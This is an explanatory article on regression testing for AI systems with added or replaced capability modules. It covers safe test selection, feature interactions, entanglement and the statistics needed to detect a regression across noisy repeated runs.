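# Regression testing of AI systems that gain new capability modules

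## What regression testing is and what a new module puts at risk

Regression testing means re-running existing tests after a system changes to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Each such failure is called a regression. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, where researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also need it because they keep giving those systems new parts, such as a retrained grasping routine for a robot or a new search engine for a chatbot. Choosing which tests to re-run is harder for AI systems than for ordinary software because much of what an AI system does arises from interactions among its parts, and developers have no list of all the functions a changed part could disturb.

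### Retesting ordinary software

Suppose a programmer changes the way an online shop calculates discounts. The shop's developers keep a suite of tests, each of which gives the program a fixed input and compares the output with a stored correct answer. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (Das and Gary, 2025) represents a test case as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification requires. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, which for the shop is the stored answer. The developers run the suite on the changed program. If a test of the delivery charges passed before the change and fails after it, they have found a regression, even though the programmer didn't touch the code for delivery charges.

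People run regression tests in large part because a change to one part of a system can break a distant part. NASA's *R076*, a handbook entry on incomplete regression testing, warns that a bug fix or new feature can introduce defects into unrelated modules that worked before. Under *SWE-191*, a requirement in the same handbook, project managers must plan and run regression tests to demonstrate that a change has introduced no defects or security vulnerabilities into software that had already passed its tests.

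Das and Gary use sets to distinguish regression tests from tests of a new feature. Let S₁ and T₁ be the specifications and tests of the old version, and S₂ and T₂ those of the new one. The regression tests are T₁ ∩ T₂, the tests carried forward, and they check S₁ ∩ S₂, the behaviour that should have stayed the same. Tests written for the new behaviour, S₂ − S₁, are not regression tests, so passing all of them doesn't show whether the new part caused regressions.

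A full retest runs all of T₁ ∩ T₂. Das and Gary give it the value 1 if every carried-forward test has the same outcome in both versions, and 0 otherwise. (Read strictly, that would also flag a test that used to fail and now passes. A regression is only the change for the worse.)

Test suites grow as software grows, until re-running every test becomes impractical, according to the literature review *State of Practical Applicability of Regression Testing Research* (2023). *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose largest code repositories receive up to 100 changes a day. Its engineers could not run the full suite after each change, so they let the tests accumulate and ran them overnight.

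The alternative is regression test selection, which re-runs only some of the existing tests. The classical method analyses the source code to trace which statements the edited lines can influence, then re-runs the tests that exercise those statements. NASA describes a selection technique as safe if, under well-defined conditions, it leaves out no test that would have revealed a fault. Plyusnin and colleagues instead trained a model on past test failures to predict which tests a change would break. In production it selected 15% of the tests and caught over 95% of the failures. That trade-off works well for a mobile app, but it does not guarantee that the skipped tests would have passed. For safety-critical code, NASA requires the software safety tests to be run again even after a minor change.

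Safe test selection depends on being able to tell from a change how it could affect the system's behaviour. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, point out that this fails when the change is a retrained neural network. Retraining changes the network's learned numerical weights, and a dependency graph of the source code doesn't show how its behaviour has changed as a result.

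### Four kinds of capability module

A capability module is a part that gives a system an ability and that engineers can add or replace. A composition is a particular set of modules working together on a task.

Qin and colleagues divide a robot manipulation task into four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place) and assign a separate neural controller to each. A controller runs until it meets its own stopping condition, and then the next one takes over. The quality of this four-controller composition is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. They define a regression fault as a fall in that share after one controller is replaced with an updated version.

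An agent skill, by contrast, is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job. An agent here is a language model that can take actions such as running code and editing files. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a skill for filling in PDF forms. When the agent starts up, the name and description of every installed skill go into its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with every task. The model loads the full instructions only when they seem relevant. This matters for testing because an installed skill changes the model's input even on tasks unrelated to it.

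A retriever is the search component that finds passages for a language model to use in its answers. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-ranking method, with newer neural retrievers. On 3,452 questions from one collection, BM25 placed a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600, and a neural retriever named E5 did so for 2,959. But E5 failed on 63 of the 1,600 questions where BM25 had succeeded. Each of those 63 is a negative flip, a test item with a correct result before an update and a wrong one after it. The totals don't reveal negative flips, so testers need a paired comparison, in which they run the old and new systems on the same items and count the items whose result changes.

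The last kind of module has no clear boundary. Developers can train a new ability into an existing model by adjusting its weights, which also support the model's other abilities. In one experiment from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a query was not about food 99.6% of the time before training on nutrition tasks and 10.7% of the time afterward. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, 2026) describes how training an ability in one medium can harm an ability in another when a model uses the same weights to answer questions about images and to generate images. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose, is easier to remove than a change to the whole model, but while it is in place it still acts through the shared network.

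### Adding a module and replacing one

Adding a module puts different things at risk than replacing one does. When engineers replace a module, the baseline is the old version, and the tests most obviously at risk are those of the compositions that used it. When they add one, the baseline is the system without it, and even tasks that never needed the module can get worse.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) shows how an added module can do harm. Pandey took questions that a language model already answered correctly without a retriever and asked them again with passages supplied. Even when the passage was certain to contain the answer, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 41.6% of these questions wrong. The figure is a poor guide to current large models, because Pandey's models are small and date from 2024, and the scoring penalised correct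 answers in the wrong wording. But the experiment does show that a module can be useful in itself and still break things that worked before it was added.

Gains and losses are more evenly balanced for agent skills. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents on the same office tasks with and without libraries of skills. Across 18 comparisons, 553 cases changed from failure to success when skills were added, and 324 changed from success to failure. They ran each task only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions are due to chance.

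Replacing a module can break a system even when the new module does the same job as the old one. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports tests on short blocks of learned input, each of which makes a frozen language model perform one operation on a string of digits, such as shifting it to the left. The researchers trained blocks to work with particular partner blocks, and median accuracy on two-step tasks reached 98.0% on the smallest model. When they swapped in new partners that performed the same operations and scored at least 90% on their own, median accuracy fell to 12.7%. The tasks are artificial and the researchers devised the swap after seeing earlier results, but this is a clear example of a module that passes its own tests and fails when combined with others.

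Giving each skill its own parameters prevents some regressions, but it does not protect a task that chains skills together. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) argues for this design in robots because updating one skill does not affect others that share no weights with it. That is correct for each skill on its own, and it rules out the kind of damage seen in the nutrition experiment. But Qin and colleagues also used separate controllers, and when they replaced only the one for reaching, the change in the whole chain's success rate ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 59. The later controllers had not changed, but they presumably had to start from a different position.

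### What "emergent" means

The success of a chain of controllers is an emergent property. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) define the term in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, which they wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and whose readers were people who test military systems. By their definition, an effect is emergent if it comes from parts interacting and none of those parts has it alone. No single controller in the robot can pick an object up from one place and put it down in another, but four of them in sequence can.

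Porter and colleagues warn against using "emergent" as a synonym for "unexpected" or "undesirable". An emergent property can be expected or unexpected, and either kind can be welcome or unwelcome. The robot completing its task is expected and welcome, and testers should confirm that it still does so. They should also try to reduce the chance of unexpected, unwelcome properties. A surprise may also involve no emergence. If a self-driving car cannot tell a road from other surfaces and takes a short cut through a cornfield, the designers could have predicted this from that one component but failed to think of it. Porter and colleagues also recommend that testers ask how large an effect emergence has in a given system, since they learn little from asking only whether it exists.

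In research on language models, the phrase "emergent abilities" has another meaning. It refers to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the most common definition in the academic literature on such models, but also traces an older idea, about the collective behaviour of many simple components, to the physicist Philip Anderson in 1972 and to John Hopfield's work on neural networks in 1982. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also distinguishes the sudden appearance of abilities with scale from emergence as researchers on complex systems understand it. The definition by scale compares a large model with a small one. For regression testing, only IDA's comparison of a whole with its parts matters, because a new module alters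 the parts.

### The problem as IDA stated it in 2020

Porter and colleagues observe that an autonomous system's behaviour comes from interactions across all its subsystems, not only from their individual outputs, so it is very difficult to predict what adding or removing one will do. A new capability connected to only one component may still indirectly affect everything downstream of that connection. Feedback makes the effects even harder to predict. If a drone gains a smoke detector that reports only to the route planner, the planner will pick different routes. Those routes change what the camera sees, how much battery remains for landing, and what the smoke detector itself encounters next.

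Porter and colleagues add that even a small disturbance may eliminate an emergent behaviour that the designers wanted. A system's fragility is how readily a slight change destroys one of its functions or emergent properties, and robustness is the opposite. Systems vary in fragility, and Porter and colleagues consider sensor swaps and new capability modules inevitable during a system's life. They therefore conclude that testers "cannot assume that new capability modules will not disrupt existing functions", especially where the system relies on emergent properties. They want the amount of regression testing to be based on a risk assessment, as it already is for other software-heavy systems, with fragility as one of the inputs. Elsewhere in the report, they propose ways to measure fragility and to field risky capabilities in stages.

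They see "no clear path forward" to a testing process that works robustly, cheaply and quickly. A footnote adds that even two of these three goals may be difficult to achieve together.

The footnote gives no reasons for its claim, which is stronger than it looks. In ordinary software, a retest can routinely be two of thorough, quick and cheap. A full retest spread over many machines is thorough and quick, and an overnight run on fewer machines is thorough and cheap. Both options assume that a full retest is thorough. That assumption is shaky for a system that depends on emergent properties, because the stored tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a useful interaction that nobody designed may have no test. Learned systems can also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The most natural reading of the footnote seems to be that more money or time allows more runs of the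 old tests, but those tests may not cover the behavior that breaks.

All of this was judgement. The passage contains no count of regressions, and Porter and colleagues predict that emergent properties will be important to future systems.

Researchers have since produced several kinds of evidence. Proofs can show, under stated assumptions, that some guarantees are impossible for any method of selecting tests, and statistical calculations give the number of runs needed to detect a drop of a given size. Controlled experiments change one module and hold the rest fixed, so researchers can attribute a regression to that module, though most of these experiments use benchmarks or simulation. Records from deployed products show that regressions reach real users but seldom isolate the cause. Trials of smaller test sets measure how many regressions they miss, but only on the systems the researchers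 happened to try.

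## Why a change to one part has no known boundary

For ordinary code, a tool can prove that a change cannot affect certain tests. The proof works because each test runs only part of the code and because testers keep everything except the code the same. Retraining a network, or adding text to a language model's prompt, usually breaks at least one of these conditions.

### Safe test selection

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, start from the tests that expose a fault in the new program. No algorithm can identify exactly those tests for every program, so they look for a larger group that is easier to compute and is sure to contain them. If the old program passed a test, that test can expose a fault only if its output changes. If nothing but the code has changed, the output can change only if the test runs new or modified code, or used to run code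 that has since been deleted. Under these conditions, a tool that selects every such test is safe, meaning that it leaves out no test that would expose a fault.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The old program passed every test in the suite.
- Testers can recognise obsolete tests, whose input or expected output is no longer valid under the new specification.
- Testers hold constant everything that could influence the output, apart from the code. Rothermel and Harrold call this controlled regression testing.

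The same two researchers turned the argument into an algorithm in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). Their tool builds a control flow graph of each version of the program, with a node for each statement and an arrow to every statement that can run next. It also records which tests followed each arrow in the old version. It then moves through both graphs together from the start, comparing the text of the statements. Where the text differs, it selects every test that reached that point and goes no further along that path.

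One example is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file with a negative number (which should produce an error) and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The new version adds a statement to the error branch and removes one from the loop that processes valid numbers. The test selection tool picks the second and third tests. It skips the first because an empty file never causes the procedure to reach either edit.

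How much this saves depends on where the edit is. If a programmer adds a check at the start of the procedure, every test runs it, so the tool selects the whole suite. The guarantee that the selection is "safe" also covers only the tests that already exist.

### Retrained weights and shared prompts

If only a network's weights have changed, a tool that compares source code would find no difference and select no tests. The proof assumes that only the code has changed, so it would give the testers no guarantee in this case.

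If they told the tool to treat the weights as code, it would select every test that calls the network. In an ordinary network, every input passes through nearly all the weights, so each of those tests runs the change. The tool could still exclude tests that never use the network, such as those for a robot task that doesn't involve the retrained controller. For the rest, Qin and colleagues conclude that safety "becomes an empirical property". Researchers have to measure how many regressions a selection method misses, since they can't prove that it misses none.

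An installed agent skill adds text to the prompt on every task. This is like adding a check at the start of the averaging procedure, because every test runs it. In ordinary code, a branch that a test doesn't take cannot affect the result, but a language model has no branch that skips one sentence of its prompt. The model may well ignore the sentence on most tasks, though testers have to run the tasks to find out.

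The assumption that the old version passed its tests also fails, since nobody expects a learned system to be right every time. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) remarks that for some hard problems developers would be happy with 30% of answers correct. This assumption is the easiest to repair, because testers can set aside the tests the old version failed. But if the output varies from run to run, passing a test once doesn't show that the old version worked reliably.

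Testers need a specification to recognise obsolete tests, but as Kästner and colleagues point out, developers use machine learning precisely where they don't have one. When a new version captions a photograph differently, human judges may disagree about whether the new caption is worse.

Rothermel and Harrold list nondeterminism, timing and interaction with the outside world as obstacles to holding everything else constant, and suggest that researchers look for ways to control them before giving up on the assumption. Testers of AI agents can do some of this by fixing random seeds and replaying recorded responses from tools. A recording helps only while the new version makes the same requests as the old one, because there is no recorded response to a different request.

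### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers had a similar problem with parts they had written by hand. To them, a feature is an addition to the basic service, such as call forwarding, and a feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another behaves. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, give the example of a customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second call arrives during the first, the network can hold it or forward it, and either choice stops one of the features from working.

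Features can also conflict between users, even when no single user's features conflict. In another of their examples, user A has a feature that prevents calls to user C, and user B forwards calls to C when busy. If A calls B while B is on the phone, the network must either connect A to C or fail to forward the call. An engineer who checked each user's features separately would miss the conflict.

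Pamela Zave of AT&T collected many more cases. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes one in which Carol blocks calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol with his number in place of Alice's, so the call gets through. In another case, a traveller presses the # key to give a command to a voicemail system, but the credit-card calling feature treats it as an instruction to end the call. Zave's list of causes includes competition for a shared resource and signals with more than one meaning.

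Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful. Suppose a network has several features for handling a busy line and always applies the enabled one with the highest priority. Engineers can then add a new feature without editing the others. It will override some of them, as intended, and an old test of an overridden feature may now fail. The test is obsolete, but a tester who sees only the changed output could mistake the failure for a regression.

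Calder and colleagues conclude that the number of possible scenarios grows too fast for manual inspection or simple testing. They were writing about features whose behaviour is written down explicitly, so learning cannot be the root of the problem. Kästner and colleagues illustrate it with two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Each plugin works as specified on the original post, but when the two are combined, one receives a post that the other has already altered. Kästner and colleagues see combining learned models as a version of this problem in which even the specifications are missing.

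### Entanglement in machine-learning systems

The best-known statement of this problem for machine learning is in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015). If the typical values of one of a model's inputs change, or engineers add a new input, training may change the weight the model gives to every other input. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area, and its developers add the number of rooms. Large houses tend to have more rooms, so the model will probably rely less on floor area than before. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings and the choice of data.

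This slogan goes too far. It rests on engineering experience and the explanation that the other weights *may* all change, with no measurements of how often old functions fail. A model's weights can all shift slightly without altering any answer that matters. The principle is a good reason not to assume in advance that any function is unaffected, but it isn't a reason to expect most functions to break.

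Entanglement extends beyond a single model. Compilers can trace which code depends on which, but Sculley and colleagues found tools that do the same for data much rarer. A team may feed another team's logged predictions into its own system without telling anyone, so the owners of the model that made those predictions can't know what an update will affect. Even correcting an input can do damage, because a model trained on an input that was always slightly wrong has probably learned to compensate and will keep doing so after the fix.

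Kästner and colleagues retell an example from a 2017 study of a system that wrote captions for photographs. One model listed the objects in the picture, a second wrote 500 candidate sentences from the list, and a third chose among them. The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When the researchers gave the second model a perfect list of objects, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person either. One picture chosen to make a point doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that correcting one module can make the whole system's answer worse. In a tax program, by contrast, correcting one step should at worst expose an error already present in another.

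### Two invented examples

Some made-up numbers help to separate two difficulties, the number of combinations and the inability to predict a combination from its parts.

Suppose a system has 10 modules and its developers add an eleventh. The new module forms 10 pairs with the old ones and 45 triples, since there are 10 × 9 / 2 ways to choose two partners for it. Each old module can be present or absent alongside it, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets contain the new module, including the one where it is alone. If the system had started with 20 modules, the figures would be 20 pairs, 190 triples and 1,048,576 subsets. These are places where an interaction could occur, and in most systems the great majority are probably harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are not.

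For the second example, suppose a system completes 80% of its tasks. With module A added it completes 84%, and with module B instead it completes 83%. If the effects simply added up, both together would give 80 + 4 + 3 = 87%. The developers install both and measure 70%. The interaction effect is the difference between the measured and the expected figure:

70 − (84 + 83 − 80) = −17 percentage points.

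Defining "no interaction" by adding percentages is slightly arbitrary, but the choice matters little here. If each module instead multiplied the odds of success by a fixed factor, the expected success rate would be 86.5%. One possible cause of the interaction is that each module adds a long reference text to a prompt that has room for only one such text.

The measured effect of B depends on the testers' baseline. If they test B on the original system, they record a gain of 3 points and approve it, but if they test it on the system that already contains A, they record a loss of 14 points. They need all four configurations (neither module, A alone, B alone, and both) to measure the interaction, and would need eight to isolate a three-way interaction.

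### What modular design can contain

Engineers can design systems so that most combinations of parts don't interact. Kästner and colleagues observe that most plugins for WordPress and the Chrome browser work well together, although nobody could have checked every combination.

One method is to isolate the modules and let them communicate only through controlled channels. Android largely prevents apps from reading one another's files or internal state, and it can inspect or block the messages they exchange. Designers can also decide in advance how to settle a conflict. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each output a speed, and the car can always use the lowest. This rule settles even unforeseen conflicts, as long as they are about speed. Calder and colleagues report that some designers of telephone networks similarly restricted how features could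 combine.

Isolating modules does not help when they compete for something they all need, such as electricity or a person's attention. Modules in a language-model agent share the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Isolated modules can also affect each other physically. Kästner and colleagues describe a house where separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows all affect the same air.

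A fixed interface ensures that a replacement module accepts and produces data in the same format, which prevents failures such as a new object detector returning a list that the next module can't read. But two detectors with the same interface can both return a confidence score of 0.7 and be right at different rates. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old output until engineers have checked the new one. This protects the system that uses the old copy from the update, but its information goes out of date and engineers have to maintain several versions.

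An assume-guarantee contract specifies more than a format. It sets out what each module assumes about its input and what it guarantees to produce when that assumption holds. A robot's grasping controller might assume that the hand starts within two centimetres of the object, and its reaching controller might guarantee to leave the hand there. If every guarantee satisfies the next module's assumption, the chain works. Engineers can then replace a controller without retesting the whole chain if the new one accepts at least the same inputs and guarantees at least as much.

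Learned modules seldom have such guarantees. Developers usually measure accuracy over a sample of inputs, and Kästner and colleagues note that accuracy figures don't compose in the same way. A contract can allow for some failures, so if each of four controllers fails at most 1% of the time from *any* starting point its contract permits, the chain fails at most 4% of the time. A 1% failure rate *averaged* over the starting points in a test doesn't guarantee that limit. A new reaching controller might leave the hand in positions that were rare in the test and difficult for the grasping controller. This may be how some replacements ruined the whole chain in Qin and colleagues' robot experiment.

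Freezing a network's weights guarantees that it still computes the same function, so training a new module cannot erase an ability stored in it. But its input can change. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers froze the language model, yet accuracy collapsed when they put its learned blocks in new combinations. New text in a shared prompt can affect a frozen model in the same way.

A change can still spread through feedback loops despite all of these measures. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. If the product system improves, visitors click on different things, and the review system may change its behaviour in response, even if the two systems exchange no data directly. Freezing the weights of both would stop them from learning from the new clicks, but visitors would still behave differently.

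### Evidence that most faults involve few factors

Evidence also supports the reply. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that software failures in a variety of fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarises this line of research in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, which says that one or two factors caused most of the failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and all or nearly all involved no more than six.

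If that holds for AI modules, testers can use a covering array instead of testing all 1,024 subsets. A covering array is a small set of configurations that together include every combination of settings for any two modules, or any three, and so on. With three modules that can each be on or off, four configurations cover every pair of settings: all off, and each of the three ways to have exactly two on. With 11 modules, seven of the 2,048 possible configurations are enough to cover every pair.

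The guarantee has conditions, as safe test selection does. Kuhn and colleagues require that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events, but an agent's work consists largely of long sequences of events. NIST's abstract of the study, titled *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, also restricts the claim to variables with a small set of discrete values. Whether a module is installed is such a variable, but the text of a user's request is not. A covering array also works best when a bad combination fails every time. In the invented example, A and B together still succeed on 70% of tasks, so one successful run would prove very little.

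Testers have begun to use combinatorial interaction testing on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). But *TestifAI* (2026) notes that work on deep learning has used it to generate varied test inputs, without trying to predict how interactions change a model's behaviour. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in templates for test problems and found that language models' failures clustered on a small subset of those values, which should make them easier to search for than random failures. However, this finding concerns inputs to a single model and doesn't establish how many modules it takes to cause a regression.

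Porter and colleagues expected that examining pairs would not be enough, at least for separate autonomous systems operating together. They argued that the effect of two systems on each other can alter a third, and that some effects may require several systems at once. Neither their prediction nor the NIST figures, which come from conventional software, shows how many factors a typical regression in a modular AI system involves. Testing all pairs first still seems sensible, since it takes less effort than the alternatives and would have caught the loss in the invented example if the testers had run enough tasks.

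### Redundancy and degrees of fragility

Some emergent properties survive changes to the parts because the system has more than one way to produce them. In another invented example, three classifiers vote on each case. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, which is more accurate than any of the three alone. If an update reduces one classifier's accuracy to 80%, the majority's accuracy falls only to 95.4%. In a chain of three steps that must all succeed, the same update would reduce the success rate from 72.9% to 64.8%.

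The vote is more robust than the chain, but a different update could still damage it. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model in such a group can make the group worse if its errors become more like those of the others. Suppose the new version of the third classifier is right 92% of the time, up from 90%, but errs only on cases that the first classifier also gets wrong. The accuracy of the vote drops from 97.2% to 91.8%. The updated module passes its own test with a better score, but the system loses most of the benefit of voting.

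Learned modules can provide redundancy that nobody designed. In the captioning system, the sentence-writing model usually compensated for mistakes in the list of objects. This helps when a module gets slightly worse, but a module that has adapted to another's mistakes may do badly when someone corrects them. Redundancy can also hide failures. If an agent can find a file with a search tool or by listing the folders, an update that breaks the search tool may not fail any tests. The failure appears only when a later change removes the folder listing, and testers who compare the versions just before and after that change will blame the wrong update.

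## How many test runs it takes to detect a regression

Suppose a system passes each of 100 unrelated tasks 90% of the time. Testers run every task once, change nothing, and run them all again. The chance that a given task passes the first time and fails the second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so they should expect about nine apparent regressions and, by the same calculation, about nine apparent gains. If they had installed a new module between the runs, they could easily have blamed it for all the regressions.

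Running each task once before and once after adding the module can also miss a real regression. If the module cut one task's pass rate from 90% to 60%, that task would pass before and fail after only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and that result would look the same as a false alarm.

### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 software problems. The success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. If developers run each version only once, a 3-point fall after an update could therefore be chance.

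Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the differences between runs. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, and at zero the model should always choose the likeliest one. But computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. This can change which word ranks highest, and once one word differs, the rest may too. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

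*WatchPoint* (2026) incidentally measures how much results vary between runs. It compares web-development agents with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback comes only after a first attempt has failed, so first attempts should match in both conditions, but their results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran one agent five times on 32 scenarios. Its overall score barely moved (a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale), but 16 of the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others, so a steady average is weak evidence that individual functions are steady.

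Language models that grade other systems can also change their behaviour over time, as *Who Drifted* (2026) discusses. Testers who suspect this can have the current grader re-mark the old version's stored answers.

### Comparing the versions item by item

The changed items in a paired comparison are either losses (from pass to fail) or gains (from fail to pass). Items with the same result in both versions carry no information about which version is better. If the two versions are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. McNemar's test (1947) gives the p-value, which is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference. Nine losses and nine gains are no evidence of a difference, while fifteen losses and five gains have a p-value of about 4%.

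Small test suites can't produce a low enough p-value unless the loss is large. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the exact version of the test needs at least six tasks to change result, all in the same direction, so a suite of 60 tasks cannot detect a net loss of less than 10 points. Testers who look only for losses can use a one-sided test, which needs five. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), common advice to developers is to assemble 10 to 50 test cases. That many cases can reveal a function that has stopped working, but not one that has become slightly less reliable.

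Pairing helps because a question that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one too. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are each right about half the time and differ on 10% of questions. Testers who treated the two scores as independent would overestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing does not help with the 100 tasks at the start of this section, because they are all equally hard and every difference between runs is due to chance.

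Repeating the test runs reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The remaining noise from the choice of questions doesn't matter if the suite is a complete list of what the system must do, but it does if the suite is a sample of what users might ask.

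### The sample size

Let D be the share of items that change in either direction, and d the net loss, meaning the share of losses minus the share of gains. The number of paired items needed is approximately

n ≈ (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of size d. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of it to language models.

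| Items that change (D) | Net loss (d) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | about 310 |
| 10% | 2 points | about 1,960 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 7,840 |
| 3% | 2 points | about 590 |
| 18% | 2 points | about 3,530 |

Halving the loss that testers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of pairs they need. That number also depends on D, the share of items that change, so *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats the smallest detectable effect as a property of the particular comparison, not of the sample size alone. Testers don't know D in advance, but they can get a minimum estimate by running the old version twice.

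For coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each version through the 500 problems, or 4,500 attempts per version. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs. The typical variation they measured implies that the results on about 22% of problems change between two identical runs. With that value of D, the formula above gives nearly the same answer for a 2-point loss, about 4,400 pairs.

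Kübler and colleagues applied paired testing to language models compressed by storing numbers less precisely. Rerunning an unchanged model altered the result on 1.3% of about 25,000 questions, and moving it to other hardware or software altered up to 2.8%. The test flagged none of these harmless changes. For one compressed model, it found a drop of 0.79 points with a p-value of about 0.00002, which is strong evidence of a real decline.

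Their headline result, the detection of a 0.3-point drop in a larger model, is much less secure. They ran three versions of the test and flagged a regression if any p-value was below 5%. The lowest was 2.5%, which a standard correction for running three tests would raise to 7.5%. By the formula, they would have needed about 39,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, and they had about 20,000.

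They also suggest removing questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these nearly halved the test, but the shorter test missed 14% of the changes that one compressed model caused. That may be a good trade when testing a compressed model. It is riskier when testing a new module, because the removed questions include those the old version always passed, which users are most likely to depend on.

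In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) tries to find coding tasks that are informative even when run only once, and 22 of 113 tasks met Conn's criterion. Conn then used selected tasks to revise an agent's skills and instructions. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but this gain could have been chance (p = 0.33).

### When the average rises

A higher average can hide losses, as it did for the retriever E5 and for Tank and Nama's agents. Suppose a system scores 80% on 1,000 items, and a new version fixes 80 of them and breaks 50. The score rises to 83%, and McNemar's test shows that the improvement is probably real.

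McNemar's test cannot show which of the 50 losses are regressions, because it only compares total losses with total gains. Testers can run the old version twice to see how many losses to expect by chance. They can then rerun the 50 items many times on both versions, leaving out the original results because the items were chosen for having passed before and failed after. Telling a 90% pass rate from a 60% one takes about 30 runs per item on each version, or 3,000 runs for all 50 items.

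Kübler and colleagues warn against using the number of changed items as a sign of damage. Two of their compressed models changed the results on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions, but only the second lost accuracy. They are right about overall accuracy, but the first model's 8.7% is still far more than the 1.3% from a plain rerun, so compression did change many of its results. If its losses were mostly in one function and its gains in another, the system would be worse for people who used the function with the losses.

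### Functions that should never fail

Some functions, such as stopping a robot when someone steps in front of it, need a different calculation because even rare failures matter. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 runs. If one of 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

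The rule applies only to situations like those in the test, and it doesn't compare versions. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, testers would still see no failures in 300 runs 22% of the time.

### Testing many functions

If a system has 50 functions and testers want to detect a 2-point loss in any of them, they need about 1,960 pairs for each, or 98,000 in total. With a 5% threshold and independent tests, the probability of wrongly finding a change in at least one function is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

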